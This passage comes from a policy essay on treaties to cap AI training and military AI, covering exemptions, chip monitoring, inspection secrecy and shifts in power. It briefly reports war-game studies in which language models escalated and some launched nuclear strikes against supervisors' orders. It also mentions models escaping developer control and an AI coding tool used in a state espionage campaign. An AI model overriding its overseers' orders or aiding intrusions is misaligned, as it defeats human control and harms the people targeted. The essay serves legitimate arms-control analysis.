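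The case for focusing on armies rests partly on how models behave in war games. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five language models played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases most used extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Both studies relied on simulations, and the models they tested are now old. Those models were also ordinary commercial products, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, so the evidence for a special military danger came from civilian AI.

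Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. By this definition, a commercial model becomes military once armed forces use it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a treaty caps the training compute of military systems at 10^25 FLOP. An army buys a commercial model trained with 10^26 FLOP and trains it further on its own data with another 10^23 FLOP. If the treaty counts only the army's own training, the total is 1% of the cap, and the army can use a frontier model. If the treaty counts all the training, the total is about ten times the cap, and the army can't use the model even for administrative tasks such as booking travel.

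Fujimoto and Benz concede that civilian and military applications are technically hard to tell apart, and they expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify than the ban on biological weapons.

Governments would also be negotiating over the balance of military power from the first day, with no civilian benefits to make concessions easier to accept. Of the four options, this one therefore leads most directly to bargaining over other weapons. A country with fewer soldiers or missiles than its rival might well refuse to limit its military AI unless the rival gave up some of those forces.

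### Limits on all large training runs

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, propose a draft agreement that limits AI training regardless of who does it, so it does not need to distinguish civilian from military AI. The draft contains no military exemption. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP by each government and everyone in its jurisdiction, so it covers military laboratories and the companies that supply them.

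A trainer would need permission for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and would first have to report its code, its data and the number of operations it expected to use. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspector could therefore stop a run of this size at the other's military laboratories. Inspectors could examine the training data under supervision but could not take any of it away.

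The draft would also require each government to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Each government would give the new international authority a register of the chips, with their locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The limit of 16 fits the draft's limits on training. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take years.

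Military and intelligence data centres would fall under these rules even if they did no AI work, because others would need to know that they weren't training models. In one concession, under Article VII, sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope this will make the agreement more acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but admit that other parties might find it unfair.

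A universal limit is attractive because no one can escape it by relabelling a project. If the United States moved a training run from OpenAI to an air force laboratory, the limit would still apply. This matters especially to Scher and colleagues, who fear that a superintelligent system would threaten everyone, regardless of who built it. A military exemption would leave that danger in place and might encourage the most secretive organisations to take over the work.

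The draft would leave many military uses of AI untouched. Armies could keep existing models and train them further using up to 10^23 FLOP, though they would need permission to use more than 10^22. They could also train small specialised models without telling anyone. For example, a program that recognises tanks in drone footage can need far less than 10^22 FLOP. The international authority could allow exceptions above the main limit for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which the draft mentions as examples. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

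Under the draft treaty, the armed forces would have to give up all future frontier models, and a rival's officials would help decide what they could train instead. Although the treaty would formally cover only AI, governments would judge it as a limit on military power. Its enforcement terms reach even further into military affairs. Article XII would let parties respond to a dangerous AI project with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Defence ministries would be very unlikely to approve this clause without first asking how it would affect their alliances and war plans.

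Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory, which brings a territorial dispute into the negotiations. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing the agreement, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors visit its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Following this precedent would let diplomats avoid the question of who may sign, but China would still have an interest in the chip factories.

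### Limits on named uses

The narrowest option is to forbid a short list of uses without restricting training. The usual example is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese leaders endorsed the principle of human control in November 2024. Both sides would give up little under such a ban, since neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. It would not require a definition of civilian AI or a register of chips, and it would not limit the size of companies' models.

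Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the danger with an incident from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he judged it a false alarm and did not. The alarm had been caused by sunlight on clouds. An automated system that followed the procedure might have set off a Soviet response.

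States have some experience with banning weapons by their purpose. A 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that it sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical features, so states did not have to predict how the technology would develop, and that the ban has held so far. However, blinding lasers were not very valuable to armies, and a blinded soldier is evidence of a violation, while advice from an AI system inside a command bunker leaves no such trace.

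Even an honest government might disagree with its rival about where the forbidden use begins. The Pentagon has been building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control to connect its forces. According to Fujimoto and Benz, AI is central to the part of the plan that turns incoming data into a picture of events, and the department also intends to connect nuclear command and communications to the network. A ban on AI "launching" weapons would permit a human to make every launch decision while relying on AI for the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of options.

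Rules are easier to check when they cover behaviour that others can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should act near other countries' forces, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. A captain could tell whether an unmanned vessel had come too close without knowing anything about its software. But the owner could change the vessel's behaviour overnight with an update, so good conduct in peacetime would not guarantee the same in war.

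Limits on named uses of AI are probably the best candidates for a separate agreement in the near future, because each government would give up little. They would also help least with the dangers that worry Scher and colleagues. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, for example, would not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen or from escaping its developer's control.

The options treat the same system very differently, as the table shows.

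| Scope | Commercial frontier model that an army also uses | Frontier model from a military laboratory | Small targeting model from a military laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI only, judged by the builder | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Military AI only, with a compute limit | Covered once the army uses it | Covered | Covered, but probably under the limit |
| All large training runs | Covered | Covered | Usually too small to count |
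| Named uses only | Only in a forbidden use | Only in a forbidden use | Only in a forbidden use |

### Would a military exemption work?

Negotiators who preferred a universal limit might still have to add a military exemption to win their defence ministries' approval. Two older agreements show how they might word the exemption.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention applies to both armies and companies, and classifies chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military activities that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. An army can fuel rockets with poisonous hydrazine, and can keep a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks. The definition also covers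 newly invented poisons, because it includes any toxic chemical, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists.

This definition is workable because quantity is evidence of purpose. The convention allows each country no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, so an inspector who found 50 tonnes of sarin would not have to ask what the owner meant to do with it. Inspectors would have much less evidence of purpose with software. An army needs only one copy of a model and can make thousands more at almost no cost. The size of the training run doesn't reveal the purpose either. A purpose test might still work for specialised models, such as one trained mainly on records of air strikes.

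Governments can also disagree about which purposes a treaty permits. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 100 of the hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed for years about whether that covered such drugs. Its members decided only in December 2021, against Russian opposition, that using them as aerosols was inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. A clause allowing AI for "defensive" cyber operations would probably cause similar disputes, and AI models would change a good deal if settling them also took 19 years.

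Nuclear safeguards include an exemption for a military activity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members without nuclear weapons power warships with reactors, but navies don't want inspectors aboard their submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1972, therefore lets a country remove nuclear material from inspection while the material is in a permitted military use.

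The country must promise not to use the material for weapons. It must also make an arrangement with the agency that sets out, as far as possible, how long the exemption will last. The country must keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the material. Inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it.

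This is a large gap on paper. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and analysts estimate that one reactor can hold hundreds of kilograms of it. The agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. The gap has caused little harm so far, mainly because hardly anyone has tried to use it. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea in 1989. The next serious test came in 2021, when Australia agreed to acquire such submarines with American and British help. To reassure other countries, Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel and plans to receive its reactors as sealed units, but China has still objected.

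An AI treaty with a similar clause would let a government withdraw some chips from monitoring for military work if it declared how many. But the number of chips would reveal much less about their use than the amount of uranium does. Fuel inside a submarine's reactor is hard to turn into a bomb without taking the submarine out of service, and the country would eventually have to account for it. A cluster could run a navy's logistics software one day and begin a forbidden training run the next, and no material would be missing afterwards.

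Based on the figures Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, such an exemption would quickly undo their cap. At the same efficiency, 1,000 exempt H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 would take under three hours. The larger cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 12 days. An exemption for only 16 chips would barely weaken the cap, but it would be of little use to an army that wanted its own frontier models.

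## Can compliance be checked without exposing other military secrets?

If a treaty exempts military computers from monitoring, a government can use them for forbidden AI training. If it doesn't, foreign inspectors will learn something about machines that also serve a navy or an intelligence agency. Governments have faced this choice with other weapons and have usually refused inspections that would show a rival much more than the treaty required.

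### Why governments refuse inspections

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because inspectors looking for a banned weapon also see other things, such as gaps in a base's defences or aircraft that can't fly.

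An acceptable agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough that a government expects them to catch it if it cheats. It must also limit what they see, so that the government's rival would gain more by keeping to the agreement than by exploiting the information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. If the most access it can safely allow gives them a 40% chance, no inspection scheme will work, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race. If it could safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, any scheme with a 60% to 70% chance of detection would work.

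In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, two states can always find a deal if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. The model's assumptions favor arms control, since inspections cost nothing and each state knows what the other stands to gain. Still, it helps explain why so many researchers working on AI treaties look for ways to prove compliance without revealing anything else.

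How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the activity being checked. A ban on making fissile material needs inspectors at a few large plants, but a ban on turning existing material into bombs would need them at many military bases, because that work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as tests of conventional explosives. Exposure also depends on the country, since a government with a free press and privately owned facilities has fewer secrets for inspectors to uncover than one whose army owns the facilities. The same inspection rights in an AI treaty could therefore expose more secrets in a closed country than in an open one.

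Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. These arms races account for almost 40% of all spending on arms in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspection.

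### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, later connected this conflict to the two properties of dual-use technology introduced earlier. *Dual Use Deception* (2024), from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, summarises their argument. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to tell a weapon from a civilian product, and if integration is also high, they see a lot of other things in the process.

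In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Some of these technologies changed over time, so they divided the history into 29 episodes. They scored distinguishability by physical appearance, production methods, deployment patterns and how quickly civilian equipment could be converted to military use. They scored integration by how many purposes the technology served and how cheap it was to adopt.

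| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft: often agreements, with no inspectors or tightly restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology: some agreements, including intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, such as drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

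Nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. They raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme, and they thought inspections might reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

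Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. The five episodes in this zone are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. They found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

A technology can become easier or harder to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Two years earlier, American intelligence had reported that the Soviet space programme shared rockets and launch sites with the missile force. The United States therefore asked to inspect both space and missile facilities, and the Soviet Union refused.

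By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become more distinct. Both countries kept new intercontinental missiles in hardened silos at isolated sites, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on well-known open pads. A 1971 intelligence estimate shows that American analysts could tell Soviet missiles from space rockets without visiting the sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, which made the 1972 freeze on missile launchers easier to reach.

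Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets. Coe and Vaynman put more weight on each side's improved ability to monitor the other from outside. Both probably mattered, since silos were easy to recognise but the two countries needed satellites to see them.

Space technology went the opposite way. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts were fairly confident they could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon. During the 1970s, armed forces came to rely on satellites for reconnaissance, navigation and targeting, and companies began to use them too. New spacecraft could also dock with a satellite to repair or disable it.

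When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States considered the Shuttle civilian and refused, but its officials struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle would never attack a satellite. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also destroy satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

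Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union can't fully explain the first failure, because the two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress. Poor relations may explain more of the failure in the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

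### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail because of this problem. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian. Governments would refuse, because even a little information about an algorithm might reveal how other forces or commercial products work. CISAC reports that they also put AI foundation models, the general-purpose models from which developers build other products, in the dead zone. They think states would do better to control the weapons that AI changes, or how states use AI.

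Vaynman and Volpe's evidence for this forecast is indirect. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that only support weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors, communications and manufacturing methods. AI mostly resembles these excluded technologies. Vaynman and Volpe point out that including them would have appeared to strengthen their case, because no agreements limit them. But they think states had little to gain from such limits, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about inspection. The dead zone is also small. The lack of a treaty on motor vehicles, for example, may show only that governments had little reason to want one.

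The forecast also applies better to software than to the machines that train it. Daley places the computing behind frontier AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips draws power, gives off heat and depends on a narrow supply chain, so outsiders can observe a good deal. But the same cluster may do commercial work one week and intelligence work the next. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) followed foundation models from their inputs to their deployment and found civilian and military uses hard to separate at every stage. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, considered computing power the most promising place to try to separate them.

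An agreement that caps all large training runs, whoever carries them out, makes inspection easier because low distinguishability between military and civilian AI matters much less. But inspectors still have to examine clusters that may do secret work, so high integration remains as much of a problem as before.

Vaynman and Volpe are therefore probably right about limits on military uses of AI but too pessimistic about limits on training. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting the operations used in training is easier and comes closer to a physical measurement, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

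### How inspectors could monitor training

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find undeclared existing chips, and establish what the declared ones are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work this way in *How to Catch a GPU* and compare eight proposals for doing it. They expect hidden chips to become the weak point as violations come to require less computing.

Each government would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Tracking new chips is easier because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also describes chips that could report their own location. Servers in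 known places would measure how long a chip took to reply, which limits how far away it can be. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

Public information already accounts for many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A complete register would help inspectors more, but it would also give a rival a list of places to bomb or sabotage in a war.

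**Looking for hidden sites.** A data centre with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample above that size and none below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help somewhat, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

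These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state working hard at it could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They base the 10-megawatt limit on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Scher and Thiergart call one method "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of every job its chips have run, and inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that the unconfirmed chip time couldn't have produced a forbidden model. They might repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results.

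Researchers are also looking for evidence that doesn't depend on reading the operator's code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone set only a loose limit on how much hidden work a chip could be doing, though further checks can tighten it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data centre instead of monitoring each chip. Such evidence could help show that a known cluster did no undeclared work, but it can't reveal a cluster that inspectors don't know about.

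Most of these methods need years of research before anyone could rely on them against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because more access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk around a data centre, interview its staff and watch the screens doesn't need a perfect power sensor, but also sees the most secrets. If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to accept more exposure than if they waited for better tools.

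Governments could practise verification without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods first on exported chips, whose users the United States already wants to identify. It rates checking whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business as not invasive, and auditing the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as relatively invasive. It also rates remote video inspections as relatively invasive, but only during setup. However, exporters have leverage over buyers that they wouldn't have over another country's army.

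### An exempt military site

We can estimate how much inspectors would need to see by assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's advertised peak in a number format common in training. A training run's length in seconds is then its total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and this rate.

For example, 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Sixteen chips would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips run close to their peak speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, other proposals set the cap as high as 10^27 FLOP, so the table includes both caps.

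| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

These times assume no breakdowns or failed experiments, but they are roughly right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. At the rate assumed here, 200,000 chips would take nearly five months to complete that run.

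Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and exempts a navy's data centre with 10,000 chips. The navy says it uses the chips to plan supplies and analyse sonar recordings. If inspectors could only visit once a month to count the chips, the navy could complete ten forbidden training runs between visits without changing the chip count.

Without the exemption, inspectors could try compute accounting. The site can perform about 10^25 operations a month, so a forbidden run would take up roughly a tenth of its monthly capacity. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the month's chip time. But if the navy spread the run over a year, it would take up less than 1% of capacity, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99%. Such complete records would show when the navy was busiest, perhaps including a surge of work before an operation.

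Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text between users and a model, but not the much larger flow of data needed for groups to train a model together efficiently. The navy's 10,000 chips would make 78 such groups. A single group would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have time to notice. They would mainly have to check cables and switches, and would not need to examine the navy's software.

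The navy might accept this if it only wanted to run models that others had trained. It could no longer train large models of its own, which is the purpose of the cap. The limits would also become less effective as researchers learned to train models across slow connections.

### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

How quickly a fixed compute threshold weakens depends on how fast training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 tests. To estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, they compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest to better methods and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

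At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, 2.8 × 10^22 after two and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. The last figure is less than half of what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone use without permission. The 16 chips that need five years today could reach the same capability in ten months after one year, seven weeks after two and about eight days after three.

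The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, depending on which family of Meta's models they used for the comparison. The 16 chips would always need five years if there were no improvement, but only about five weeks after one year of progress at the fiftyfold rate. The estimate also comes from a period when companies could research freely. A treaty that restricted research might slow these gains, but inspectors would then have to monitor scientists' research as well as the use of machines.

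Compute thresholds already miss some of the strongest models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report in Chinese, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. It attributes the figures to Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan.

Kaplan also showed that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, can greatly improve a model after its initial training on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. A treaty that counted only the initial training would miss this improvement. If it counted the later training too, inspectors would have to track many smaller jobs and would probably learn more about how the developer works.

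### Does better monitoring mean better spying?

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because governments can use the same information for other purposes. In August 2026 Daley applied this argument to AI, using a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without capping them.

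Even a short monthly report on chip use could reveal a lot. Daley suggests that a series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, while records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases to estimate when the next model would be ready. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

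Daley fears a feedback loop in which a government worried about spying withholds some of its data, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's legislature then demand more access, which makes the first government worry even more about spying. Better analysis can speed up this loop, because it makes each piece of data more useful both for catching violations and for discovering secrets.

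The argument doesn't show that verification must fail. In the 1963 dispute over inspections of nuclear tests, governments had to decide how much doubt they could accept, and they would have to do so again over AI. Daley thinks they could prepare by testing monitoring tools together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists from many countries did this for two decades before the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner. Publishing those results is also risky because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, research on verification can guide evaders.

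#### Managed access

One reply to Daley is that a country could let inspectors in but control what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country facing a surprise inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and shut down computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. At the navy's data centre, inspectors might count chips and test the connections with the screens off. But nobody knows how well this would work between rivals under pressure, because no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

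AI companies have begun to try something similar. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR, a non-profit research group, examine internal data and interview staff about how quickly its AI was improving. Anthropic then cut a lot from the published report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors go faster. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

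Anthropic had invited METR, and readers could decide for themselves whether to trust METR. The Chinese government would have much less reason to trust a heavily redacted report on an American military site. It would need to have its own inspectors see the redacted parts or trust someone else who had seen them.

#### Proofs that reveal only compliance

Another option is to show a rival whether a state is complying without revealing the underlying data. Nuclear researchers have built detectors that measure a warhead's radiation but show only a green or red light, so inspectors can confirm the warhead is real without learning its design. Cryptographers have a related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

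An AI developer might save copies of a model at several points during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the developer changed the copy afterwards. Equipment that both sides trusted could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and report only whether the result matched. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They think one version could be ready in under two years and would fit existing chips.

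These methods would expose far less than letting an inspector read the records. But they require equipment that neither government could secretly alter, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing centre "a tall order". Daley adds that researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks but haven't shown that the same approach would withstand a determined state. Even a perfect proof about one data centre wouldn't cover undeclared ones, so intelligence agencies would still have to search for hidden sites.

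### Wider transparency or narrower limits?

Negotiators will probably start with narrower limits because these are easier to verify. A military site with 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and satellites would probably miss it, so inspectors would need access to almost every data centre, including military ones. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips would take about eight years to exceed the limit, so inspectors could leave many small military sites alone and concentrate on the largest clusters. An agreement only to declare large training runs would require even less inspection, because a government that broke it would be hiding a model it was already free to build.

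Wider military transparency could make a stricter cap easier to accept. If the United States and China already inspected each other's bases under another treaty, a visit to a data centre would reveal less new information. But little such transparency exists. Rakotoarimanga notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026) that the end of New START removed the last binding system of transparency between American and Russian nuclear forces. China was never part of that system. Making an AI agreement wait for new military inspections could delay it for many years.

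A high cap would delay the need to inspect military sites, but perhaps not for long. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then in three years a site with 10,000 chips could train in about two weeks a model that would take it eight years today. Negotiators would then have to either lower the cap and inspect military sites, or keep a cap that no longer stopped anyone from building the models it was meant to prevent.

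## Would AI limits shift the balance of power enough to require wider concessions?

A cap strict enough to prevent more capable models would also slow their military use, and a side that expected to lose much more than its rival would want compensation. The case for linking AI limits to wider military agreements therefore depends heavily on how useful frontier AI is in war, and the evidence on that is much better for some kinds of military power than for others.

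### What AI could do to the military balance

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes two cases. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and that roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. Five months later the company's Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. A country that finds such flaws first can repair its own networks and break into its rival's. A cap that blocked better models would deprive its intelligence services of a capability they already use.

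AI limits would have a more mixed effect on conventional war. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, points to Ukraine, where unmanned systems and digital operations have cast doubt on how well large weapons platforms can survive. But many drones need only small, specialised models, which a cap on large training runs would barely affect. Frontier models might matter more for planning. The paper describes "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several decisions later. A commander whose models could predict consequences eight decisions ahead might set traps for one whose models could predict only five. This is conjecture, and it assumes that armies can use such advice. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on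 how well the armed forces absorb it.

With nuclear forces, the concern is mostly about what AI might help scientists discover. A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, and missile submarines are likely to survive because they are so hard to find. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a hull from background noise. Better superconductors would make more sensitive detectors practical, and AI may help scientists find such materials, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026. They consider a hypothetical case in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines could be obsolete before its first patrol.

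Missile defence is the most speculative case. The defender has only minutes to tell warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each warhead. Better software might help with both tasks, but it can't supply more interceptors, and the attacker could use AI to design better decoys. There is little public evidence that frontier models have improved any missile defence.

Small gains in finding and intercepting missiles could still add up, especially against a small arsenal. In a hypothetical case, a surprise attack destroys 90% of a country's warheads and defences stop half of those it fires back. A country with 600 warheads, about China's number, would land 30, and one with 4,000, about America's number, would land 200. If AI raised the two percentages to 97% and 80%, the smaller arsenal would land about four warheads and the larger one 24. China therefore has more to fear than the United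 States from AI that is good at finding and intercepting missiles.

A cap would remove some of that fear, but it would also make existing strength in other weapons matter more. Chinese officials could complain that it locked in an American arsenal more than six times the size of their own. American officials could object that it took away their best hope of offsetting China's larger shipbuilding and drone industries in a war over Taiwan. Each side could sincerely believe it was getting the worse deal and ask for compensation.

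Nobody can yet say which of them would be right. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether human-level AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available. This uncertainty makes compensation hard to negotiate, because neither side knows what it would be giving up.

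### The leader and the follower

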